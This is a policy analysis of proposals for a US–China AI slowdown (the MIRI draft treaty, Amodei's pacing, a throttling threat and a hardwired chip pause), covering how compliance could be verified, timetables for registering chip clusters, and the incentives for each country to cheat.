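METR's other November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough sense of how much can change while governments prepare. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The report found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would grow about threefold during a six-month delay, tenfold during a twelve-month delay, and 32-fold over 18 months, the shortest estimate for developing secure meters on chips.

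The length of tasks AI can complete is growing at an uncertain pace. IFP used a doubling time of about seven months in August, which would mean just over a threefold increase in twelve months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests of task length exaggerate what AI can do in real workplaces, where tasks are messier, and points to slower growth in OpenAI's internal data. Task length is also not a measure of military power. A model that can write software for a week without help may not help make a missile more accurate or keep an army supplied. The figures therefore indicate how quickly a technical rule could become outdated, but not how much security a country would lose by waiting.

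### What could be checked now

The United States and China could already verify a few simple promises, given enough access. They could check compliance with a limit on the number of very large data centres, have inspectors count the chips at declared sites, or confirm that particular chips were switched off. They could also count new chips at the factories, if the host countries agreed.

Other promises cannot be checked until the necessary equipment is in place. These include any rule that lets a data centre keep operating but forbids some of its work, such as training above a threshold or running a model that has not been tested for safety. To enforce a testing rule, inspectors would need proof that the model in use is the one that passed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing a secure way to provide this proof would take one to four years.

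Better equipment may not help much in verifying some promises. Nobody can show that every copy of a model is gone, or that a country has no small hidden clusters. There is also no accepted test for whether humans control decisions about weapons. Such control is the subject of both the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the understanding Bessent reported from Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart mention autonomous weapons as a possible subject for an agreement but leave them out of their analysis.

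Even if an army kept tamper-proof records of every strike its software recommended and every approval an officer gave, inspectors would have to guess how much thought went into the approvals. An officer who approved 200 targets in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each, could seem careless but may have studied them the day before. Another officer might wait ten minutes each time and approve everything without reading it.

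A more revealing test would be to slip false targets into an exercise and count how many the officers rejected. An army could usefully run this test on itself, but it would be reluctant to let a rival watch, because the rival would learn how to deceive its officers. Good behaviour in an exercise also wouldn't prove much about behaviour in a war, when commanders would be under pressure to act faster. Nuclear command systems are even more sensitive, and neither government is likely to let the other attach a network tap to one. As a confidence-building measure, they could still exchange their written rules for approving a strike.

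## In what order do current AI proposals place their steps?

Some ways of checking compliance with an AI limit are available now, but others need years of engineering, so governments that signed an agreement soon would have to start with an incomplete verification system. Four recent proposals handle this differently.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a complete draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. Amodei would slow AI development without stopping it, beginning with his own company, Anthropic. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor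 Peter Salib propose using American pressure to bring China into a mutual slowdown.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. The plan would replace chips that can train AI models with chips that can only run them. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus and, with the economist Barry Eichengreen, in the Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

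| Proposal | First step | Who takes it | When checking starts | What leads to the next step | After a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Register and monitor the largest groups of chips | The United States and China together | Day 1 | Fixed dates: days 10 and 100, and year 2 | An explanation within 5 days, inspection, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
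| Pacing (Amodei) | Outside evaluators work inside AI companies | Anthropic, alone | At once, in one company | No strict order | Evaluators report incidents |
| Throttling for pacing (Goldstein and Salib) | A threat to hold back China's AI | The United States | With any deal that follows | China agrees to slow down too | Washington could carry out the threat |
| Hardwired pause (Mint) | Stop making chips that can train new models | The United States and China, with chip-supplying countries | At the start, on existing chips | Factories produce enough replacement chips | Cooperation may collapse, with its future benefits |

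Only the draft treaty has a timetable. The hardwired pause has a clear order but no dates. Amodei numbers his steps but treats them as a framework. Goldstein and Salib focus mainly on how to reach a deal.

### A treaty with dates

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the earlier example and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, so the most advanced training would stop as soon as the treaty took effect. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site, and either could refuse.

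The limit and the checks would therefore begin together. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The limit wouldn't have to wait for better monitoring equipment, but American companies, which own more of the chips, would probably bear most of the cost.

Governments would register the largest clusters (groups of connected chips) first. Scher and colleagues compare each deadline with the time a cluster would need to exceed the limit. They measure the cluster's size in Nvidia H100 chips and assume each chip does about 2.5 times as much work per second as in the earlier 10^26 example.

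| Chips in the cluster | Time needed to reach the limit | Deadline for registration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines suit the cluster sizes in the table well, but there are gaps between them. A cluster with slightly fewer than 10,000 chips could go unregistered until day 10, and by then could have done about eight times the permitted computation. That would still be less than a tenth of a 10^26 run, so the gain would be modest. The draft also contradicts itself. Its main text gives governments 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 chips, but the appendix with this timetable allows two years for the smallest.

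A government could gain much more from an undeclared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 chips, which could do about 150 times the permitted computation in six months.

If American intelligence then found the building, China would have five days to explain it. The treaty's governing council could order an inspection, and China would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If everyone kept to this schedule, inspectors could arrive about a week after the complaint.

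However, the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to order an inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own site. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Copying that rule would work better because neither country could block an inspection alone. The Iran deal similarly required a vote to keep sanctions lifted instead of a vote to restore them.

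If the accused government blocked an inspection, the other government would have to act on its own evidence. It could impose sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council, where both countries have vetoes. As a last resort, the draft would let it sabotage or bomb the data centre, and the accused government would have promised in advance not to retaliate. Neither nuclear power seems likely to keep that promise.

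The rule on leaving the treaty has a similar weakness. A government would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large clusters. This would reduce the risk of breakout, but a government leaving because it thought its rival was cheating would be unlikely to disarm first. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. One of their alternatives is a switch that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

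In another appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a more gradual route to the treaty, as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, warn each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems. They would negotiate limits only after these steps, while testing ways to check how chips are used. The stages have no dates, and progress depends on political will. By December 2026, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel but had issued no joint declaration on AI, so they were already following a different order.

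The draft would let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models were not capable enough to contribute much to superintelligence through ordinary use. METR has since found that AI was responsible for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, which makes that assumption doubtful. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a similar treaty, argues that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments would also have to monitor what people do with them, even on small clusters. A treaty that started after that point would therefore need more verification from the first day.

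### Evaluators before governments

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed.

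Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. That September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). A government that wanted such coordination would probably have to change the law or exempt the companies before they could safely make detailed commitments to each other.

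In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He did not put these measures in order. He also rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

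Starting with evaluators lets a company prepare to prove its compliance before it accepts a limit. Cheating inside such a company would also be hard to hide for long. If evaluators noticed a secret 100-day training run within two weeks, the company would have completed at most about a seventh of it. But the evaluators would learn nothing about a competitor that refused to admit them, or about a laboratory in China. Until other companies and governments joined, they could gain from Anthropic's restraint without breaking any promise.

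AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* applies a similar idea to governments. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. They would need no new technology, so they could start much sooner than a system that relied on special chips. But they would see far more than they needed to judge compliance, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman described.

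Anthropic's evaluators could help reduce that problem by finding out which records are needed to confirm a slowdown and which a company can keep private. Their work would give negotiators a more realistic list of what to ask for, though an American company's experience with evaluators it accepted wouldn't show how the arrangement would work with inspectors from a rival state.

### A threat before a deal

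Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, to encourage a deal that slows both countries. Chip restrictions are the most obvious tool. In effect, Washington would give up some of its power to hold China back in return for China's agreement to slow down.

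Suppose continuing the race is worth 6 points to China and a mutual slowdown is worth 4. China will refuse the slowdown. If US throttling would reduce the value of racing to 3, the slowdown becomes the better choice, but only if agreeing to it ends the throttling. If Washington would keep throttling anyway, and this reduced the value of the slowdown to 2, China should still refuse.

The proposal conflicts with Amodei's on this point. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." If the controls are not negotiable, Washington can't offer to relax them in exchange for a deal. It could compromise by keeping its ban on selling the most advanced chips while offering to relax its November 2026 rule on renting them remotely.

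A threat also gives China time to prepare. It could buy more chips before the restrictions tightened and spend more on its own factories, leaving it with more computing power if it later broke the agreement. The threat could also make it politically harder for Xi to agree if Chinese citizens reacted to it as they did to military threats in Quek and Johnston's survey. A private warning with a clear offer would be safer than a public ultimatum.

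If China agreed and then cheated, Washington could restore most restrictions quickly, although it couldn't take back chips it had already sold. China would have less protection, because a later president could resume throttling even if China had complied, much as Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018. Beijing would probably want its own rewards early, or the right to resume training as soon as Washington broke the deal.

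### Replacing the chips

The hardwired pause would begin by halting production of chips that can train new frontier models. Factories would instead make chips only for inference, which means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. These chips would restrict operations that training needs, and some could have an approved model built into their circuits. Chips with built-in models already exist, but few companies want one that will be obsolete when the next model appears. A long pause would make them more attractive.

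Making enough new chips would take time. Meanwhile, governments would have to find and register the old ones and check that nobody was using them for training. Governments would phase out the old chips as replacements arrived, perhaps keeping some at internationally governed research sites.

Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen rely heavily on the narrow supply chain for advanced chips, which would make a secret factory very hard to equip. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. According to Mint, each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

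Old chips are a more immediate problem. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A cheat with 10,000 similar chips would need at least 40 months to do the same computation, which leaves plenty of time to detect the cheating.

That advantage would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, after two years of pause, the cheat with 10,000 chips could match Astra in as little as four and a half months. The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient training to prevent this, but the ban would be difficult to enforce because a few researchers might make progress with ordinary computers. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that the pace of these improvements affects how long their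 pause could last.

Replacing the chips could still make a long pause much easier to maintain, because it would largely stop the growth in usable computing power that, in Gan's model, shortens the response time.

In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The six years before the pause would give them time to build verification equipment, but also to accumulate chips. The five-year pause is much longer than the roughly 19 months that Gan's example supports. Joint safety research that each side could verify would extend the supportable pause in that example to about 25 months, because both sides would gain more from cooperating.

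Replacing the chips also creates a new danger. A government that secretly kept 100,000 old chips might be the only one able to train a new frontier model once the rest had been scrapped. Its rival would have to rebuild production before it could restart. A careful count of old chips should therefore come before the phase-out, while each side can still respond to a hidden stock. Eichengreen and his colleagues acknowledge that the pause might fail if the census isn't complete enough.

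Fithian and Holliday assume that each government wants to pause only if it can verify that the other has paused. Holliday also thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining. A short American pause could test Chinese interest, but unilaterally scrapping training chips would be much riskier.

### Who gains from a freeze

Suppose a freeze is worth 10 points, shared between two countries. If one is ahead when the freeze begins, it gets 7 points and the other gets 3. If they are level, each gets 5. If Beijing is behind but thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of drawing level within two years, waiting offers it an average of 4.2 points instead of 3. It should wait unless it expects to lose more than 1.2 points from two more years of racing, perhaps through accidents. Washington also has a reason to wait if it expects its lead to grow.

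A frightening accident could change both calculations by making the race look more dangerous. Without one, negotiators would need to offer the follower something better than being held in second place, such as access to advanced models or time to catch up before the freeze begins.

Smaller companies and countries have the same concern. David Bellamy, a researcher at an AI institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He told WKAR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market.

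The size of the lead also affects how safely the United States could pause first. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In Gan's example the pause lasts longer, 12 months, because the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and has less and less to learn once the leader stops. The 81 per cent comes from an assumed scenario, not a measurement of Chinese AI, so an American president shouldn't count on the extra six months.

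Giving China more chips would make a freeze fairer but harder to police. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries had equally capable AI, the agreement in Gan's example would hold only if a cheater needed a lead of about seven months to gain a decisive advantage. China is more likely to accept a deal between equals, but each side would then have less time to react if the other cheated.

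### Objections from Beijing and Washington

Chinese officials have reason to suspect that pacing is meant to preserve American dominance. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time to work on safety without giving up the United States' lead, and an Anthropic paper with two scenarios for 2028 argues that democracies must lead in AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and mentioned shortages of chips. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted the strict limitations on an earlier Anthropic proposal to pause frontier development.

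The objection is strongest against a binding agreement that keeps export controls. It is weaker against Amodei's first two steps, which would slow companies in the United States and other democracies while requiring nothing of China. China is better off if those companies slow down, even if the democracies still hope to stay ahead.

Scher and colleagues offer China more equal terms. Both countries would have the same training limit, the same powers on the council and the same access to verification data. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. But American companies could keep running the models they had already trained, so China might still be behind for as long as the treaty lasted. Under the draft, China would also be expected to reveal its chips, including the 100,000 to one million H100s that Scher and colleagues estimate were smuggled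 in. China might need a promise that it would not be punished for declaring the smuggled chips.

The National Institute for Public Policy raised the main American objection, that China would cheat while American courts held American companies to the agreement. Fithian replies that the two countries don't need to trust each other, because neither would pause without verification. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI alone, so a violation large enough to advance the frontier would require much of the country's supply. The hardware argument is a good answer to the fear that China could secretly overtake the United States in the first few months, but it becomes weaker as training gets more efficient, or if Chinese factories produce many more chips before an agreement begins.

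Dealing with unequal enforcement also requires more practical measures than satellite pictures of data centres. The MIRI draft would let American and Chinese officials interview each other's researchers. Whistleblowers could report violations confidentially and seek asylum abroad. These measures might expose a company that its government was protecting, though a Chinese engineer would take a much greater personal risk than an American one.

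Scher and colleagues take seriously the R Street Institute's worry that other countries would catch up. They think a US–China agreement without global enforcement might last only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They propose denying chips to countries outside the treaty and, if necessary, using force against dangerous projects. That would stop other countries from catching up, but it would require a much larger commitment than a bilateral agreement. It could also draw the United States and China into conflicts with countries that had never accepted the limit.

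IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Neither step would bind the United States to slow down, so R Street's fear that other countries would catch up doesn't yet apply. But IFP also wants governments to have the option of a coordinated slowdown, and R Street fears that such talks could lead to one.
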